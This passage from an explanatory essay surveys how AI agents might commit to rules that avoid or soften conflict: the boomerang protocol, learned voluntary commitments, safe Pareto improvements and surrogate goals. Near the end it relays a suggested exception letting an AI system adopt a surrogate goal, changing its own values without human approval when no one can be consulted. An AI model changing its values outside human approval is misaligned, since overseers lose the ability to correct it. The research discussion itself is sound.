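The price market used earlier would be a weak test because leaders and followers earn almost the same in it. The products need to be closer substitutes. If a firm that charges *p* against a rival's *r* sells 16 − 2*p* + 1.8*r* units and has no costs, a leader earns about 113, a follower about 141, and two firms that choose simultaneously about 106 each. An agent that committed as eagerly in this market as in the quantity market would probably be acting out of habit, like the customers' agents that accepted the first offer they received.

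Researchers should also vary the opponent, which could be a copy of the agent, a model from another developer, or a simple program that always gives its best response. Playing against the program would show how an agent leads when it has no reason to fear punishment. Telling an agent that its rival is a copy would test whether copies avoid clashes by expecting each other to make the same choice.

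The experiment would be cheap to run. About 95 pairs of agents in each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in clashes from 16% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level. But running one model 95 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than questioning 95 people, so the researchers would need several models. To answer League and Dawson's objection, they should also repeat the game with the same payoffs but describe it in turn as a market, a military crisis and a set of unlabelled choices.

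## Commitments designed to prevent conflict

Agents that can commit to demands can also commit to rules for avoiding or settling conflicts. Some proposed rules make peace possible on almost any terms, others give agents time to back down, and others make conflict less destructive.

### Conditional commitments and the choice of terms

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple who face a Prisoner's Dilemma and may each hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, so hiring one works much like submitting Tennenholtz's program. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they can cooperate.

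Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment respond to the text of the other commitment, not to the resulting action. They prove that two players can then sustain any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Either player may still choose not to commit.

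Tennenholtz's programs sustain fewer outcomes because each program randomises separately. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. When the players randomise separately, the best equal payoff is 3.125 each on average. If they used a shared coin toss to decide who gives way, each would get 5 on average.

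To arrange the coin toss, each player submits a joint plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the fractional part of the sum of the two numbers decides who gives way, so neither player can rig the result alone. If the plans differ, both players take their fallback action, which is to fight.

The same method supports a plan worth 8 to one player and 2 to the other, and everything in between. If each player submits the plan that gives that player 8, the plans don't match and each gets 2. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that so many equilibria require a lot of coordination, but expect that talking beforehand would often be enough, as when a buyer and a seller agree on which contract to sign.

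Sauerberg and Oesterheld are less optimistic in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026). Two drivers in Chicken may each expect the other to swerve, or claim to expect this, and then neither will accept a coin toss to decide who swerves. They may first have to agree on what would happen without an agreement before they can agree on terms.

### Commitments that can come back

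The boomerang protocol gives agents time to discover a clash by making commitments binding only after a fixed period. It is named after a steering wheel that flies back to the driver who threw it out. Agents register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, which records when each arrived. Before the period ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and it reveals the decision afterwards. Only the agent that registered later may make its decision depend on the other's.

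Suppose two drivers throw out their steering wheels a second apart and the period is one minute. Both have most of that minute to notice the danger. Only the later driver can submit "withdraw if the other driver keeps going". The earlier driver keeps going, so the later driver swerves and nobody crashes. If both could withdraw conditionally, neither would know who was supposed to give way.

The decisions have to stay secret until the period ends. Otherwise an agent could prove early that it would never withdraw, and agents would race to do that instead. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment.

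The protocol mostly shifts the race to registration, but makes it less dangerous. In the quantity market, a firm that registers an output of 12 just before its rival still earns 36 more than a follower, so it might spend up to that much on a faster connection. But it no longer risks a crash, and it can use the waiting period to think. Another rule lets the earlier agent make its decision depend on a later proposal, so the two can replace a hasty outcome with one they both prefer.

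These benefits depend on agents using the system. An agent can still bind itself elsewhere, or hand its decision to a trusted intermediary who vouches for the decision without revealing it. A driver who registers second may keep going anyway to build a reputation for ruthlessness. And if agents take longer than the waiting period to discover a clash, they find out too late.

### Commitments that agents learn to make

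*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a process in which no agent can bind itself alone. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals and decides whether to accept the whole set. If all accept, the system makes them carry out their proposals; otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely. The agents learn by trial and error what to propose, when to accept, and what to do without an agreement.

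In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, and to defect when they had no agreement. Agents that learned independently, without proposing agreements, ended up defecting. In another game, an agent that exploits the other gains 2 while the exploited agent loses 1, and all other outcomes give both agents 0. No agreement covering a single round can help both, but agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns exploiting each other, which earns each an average of 0.5 per round.

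Zhu and colleagues also tested groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents that could contribute to a shared fund. The agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals. Training for this test penalised agents for proposals that would leave anyone worse off than acting independently. A developer that wanted its agent to win the largest share would have a reason to leave out this penalty.

In all these games, each agent had one action that was best for it in any single round, whatever the others did, so the outcome without an agreement was clear. Chicken has no such action. The process also can't stop an agent from binding itself before the round begins, as a driver does by throwing out the steering wheel.

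### Keeping the demands but replacing the fight

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil.

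Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert and send an army, or do neither. If both commissions demand it, the two sides fight a devastating war. Suppose the parliaments tell their commissions to choose exactly as they would have before, but to send no troops if both demand the desert. A computer simulates the war instead, and the simulated winner takes the desert unopposed. The table adapts Oesterheld and Conitzer's numbers to this case, assuming that each side is equally likely to win.

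| Outcome | Real value by default | Value the commissions act on | Real value with a simulated war |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demands, the other refrains | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both refrain | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Both demand | −3 and −3 | −3 and −3 | 1 and 1 on average |

In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. The simulation raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these probabilities to see that the simulation helps, because both countries do better if the commissions clash and neither does worse if they don't. If Aliceland would win 70% of real wars, it should win 70% of simulated ones. Aliceland would then average 1.4 after a clash and Bobbesia 0.6, both much better than the −3 each would get from a real war.

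The commissions must treat a simulated war as if it were as bad as a real one. If they acted on the simulated war's actual payoffs, each would do better to demand the desert whatever the other did. Both would then always demand it, and each country would get 1 on average. A country that had expected to get 2 because its rival would give way would be worse off for agreeing to the simulation.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same strategic structure in the same way. Each parliament's instruction must also apply only if the other parliament gives a matching one. Otherwise, a country could send its army against a rival that had agreed not to use its own.

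Sometimes one side can make a safe improvement alone. In another example, two robots share a resource that the second robot controls. The first robot's owner always gains if the robot steals, so the second robot restricts access, which slows both down. The first owner can forbid its robot to steal but tell it to choose between projects as if stealing were still allowed. The second robot can then allow free access, and both owners gain while the robots choose the same projects as before.

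If several safe improvements are available, the parties may disagree about which to adopt. Suppose a peaceful settlement could also give the whole desert to Aliceland whenever both demand it. Both settlements are better than war, but Aliceland prefers this one and Bobbesia the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. They suggest that a country could accept whichever safe improvement the other side proposes, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. That country would avoid the war but might get the smaller share of the gains.

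### Surrogate goals

An agent can also make threats against it less harmful by giving its successor a surrogate goal, an extra goal that the original agent does not value. Other agents can then threaten the surrogate goal instead of what the original agent values. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits the idea to Baumann.

In a hypothetical example, a criminal demands 50 from a company's AI system and threatens to destroy a data centre. Carrying out the threat would cost the company 200 and the criminal 10. If the system gives in 70% of the time and the criminal carries out the threat whenever it refuses, the company loses 95 on average and the criminal gains 32.

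Now suppose the company replaces the system with one that also dislikes having a certain meaningless image displayed on a public screen. The criminal can threaten to display the image, which would cost the criminal 9. If the new system gives in to this threat 70% of the time too, the criminal gains 32.3 on average, slightly more than from threatening the data centre. The company loses only 35 on average, because it doesn't care about the image.

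The system has to respond to both threats in nearly the same way. If it gave in to the new one only 60% of the time, the criminal would gain 26.4 and go back to threatening the data centre. If it gave in 80% of the time, the company would lose 40 and threats would become more profitable. The criminal also has to believe that the system will respond as designed, though the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the criminal's lower cost of carrying out the new threat could make up for some doubt.

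### Would each agent agree?

Agents all gain if they adopt the same safe improvement, but an agent may fear that others will bargain harder once they know it is willing to join. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when this fear is unjustified. In the paper's model, agents submit programs that can read each other. Each program works out the outcome that both sides' original strategies would produce. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their original strategies.

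Suppose two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. One time is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, another is worth 1 and 3 respectively, and a third is worth 1 to both. If the assistants insist on different times, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing. With renegotiation, the assistants can still insist on their owners' preferred times but fall back on the third if they clash.

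DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate, as long as it is certain that others won't punish it for this. Specifically, if no renegotiation takes place, the other program must respond to the agent's new program exactly as it would have responded to the original.

To reduce disagreement over which improvement to adopt, each agent can list the outcomes it would accept, and a fixed rule then picks one that appears on both lists. Under a similar assumption about punishment, DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each agent is willing to list enough fallback outcomes to guarantee both sides a minimum. That minimum is the least an agent would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. It is 1 in the meeting example and 0 in the example of the two countries. A rival gains nothing by provoking a clash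 to reach the fallback, because it could get at least as much by giving way.

The guarantee protects agents most when a fight would be much worse than surrender. In the earlier two-firm market, it would leave each firm with zero after a clash instead of a loss of 144, but this is still less than the 64 each would have earned without threats. When two people are dividing 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree, the guarantee may provide no protection, because an agent that concedes everything also gets nothing.

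The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that agents can count on not being punished for using safe improvements. An agent that refuses to use them might demand more from a rival simply because the rival does. The published program also offers its fallback to any rival willing to renegotiate, including one that has started to bargain more aggressively. A more conditional offer appears to solve that problem, but the Center hasn't yet confirmed this formally.

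Safe improvements can also encourage agents to demand more, much as insurance can encourage people to take risks. The Center describes an agent that would demand only 50% of a resource if it knew in advance that its rival would refuse a simulated fight. Without knowing this, it demands 60%, whether or not the rival accepts. If the rival refuses, a real fight is more likely than if nobody had proposed the simulation.

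### Promises that others can check afterwards

To trust the simulated war, each parliament has to know that the other's commission will treat it as a disaster. This requires inspecting how the commission makes decisions, which may be impossible if the parliament decides for itself. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe improvements that rely only on promises others can check afterwards from the players' actions.

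In the main example, two countries dispute part of a newly navigable seaway. Each can announce its claim or send its navy. Each writes its choice on paper instead of acting on it, and they reveal their choices together. They have promised in advance to carry out a particular lottery for each pair of choices, using public random numbers so that anyone can check the result.

| Choices | Value if they act directly | Average value using the lotteries |
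|---|---|---|
| One navy, one announcement | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Two announcements | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| Two navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

*The paper gives −5.5 for the last outcome, but its own conversion rule, 0.6 times the original value plus 2, gives −4.*

The lotteries can raise these values because they include outcomes the countries would normally avoid, in which both claim the whole seaway, including each other's established territory. In one such outcome, the country that sends its navy gets 8 and the other gets −1. In the first row of the table, the country that chose its navy has a two-thirds chance of getting 8 and otherwise gets −1.

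Some risk of war remains, because the value of −4 comes from a lottery that leads to war half the time. The countries make their own choices, so nobody can instruct them to treat a harmless outcome as a bad one. The clash therefore has to stay bad enough that they choose as they did before.

In the 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by adding an outside investor. Suppose two drivers each lose 9 in a crash, and every other outcome is worth 6 to them combined. They write down their choices and agree never to actually crash. If both write "dare", they carry out a safe outcome and pay the investor 24 between them, so each still ends up with −9. If each writes "dare" one time in six, the right to this payment is worth 2/3 on average. An investor who paid the drivers that price in advance would give each of them 1/3 whatever happened.

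This method assumes that money can compensate for every loss, which is more plausible for firms than for countries at war. It also requires that the drivers made no other commitments before the sale, because they could get a higher price by first committing to behave in ways that made a clash more likely.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods, except the one with outside investors, on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size from three to nine actions per player. When players could pay each other, safe improvements were much more common and more valuable than with earlier methods. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose among the available improvements, because they let players shift gains from one side to the other.

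### Protection that may have to come early

Agents can rule out these improvements by committing too hastily. An agent that has irrevocably bound itself to wage a real war for 60% of a resource can't later replace the war with a simulation, unless its commitment allows for one.

Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule that an AI system may never change its values without human approval. If a war had killed the humans, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone. A developer might reasonably hesitate to add this exception, since the system would then have to judge when it applied.

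Researchers know less about what happens when one side moves first. DiGiovanni and colleagues' proofs assume that agents commit simultaneously. The Center on Long-Term Risk says its unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't need this assumption, but it hasn't yet checked this precisely. An agent that announces its commitment first may influence what others commit to. DiGiovanni and colleagues add that the agent's willingness to renegotiate might reveal private information. If agreement is harder to reach after one side has moved, agents may have to adopt safe improvements before anyone makes a demand.

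An agent may also have to put a surrogate goal in place before it makes other bargaining commitments. If it expects future threats to target the surrogate goal, it can take a tougher position now, because a failed negotiation will no longer harm anything it values. If its successor gets the surrogate goal before deciding how to bargain, the successor cares whether others carry out their threats, so it has a reason to be as cautious as before.

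Advice to wait before committing could therefore delay the commitments that make conflict less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger in its plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer ones. In April 2026, it reported that the models it had used were mostly poor at reasoning about safe improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

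Committing early to a substitute for fighting is less risky than committing early to a demand, because the agent can still learn about its rival before deciding what to demand. But the choice of substitute affects who gains, so agents may commit to incompatible ones. If Aliceland commits to accepting only the settlement that gives it the desert after a clash, and Bobbesia commits to accepting only a simulated war, they could still end up fighting a real war.
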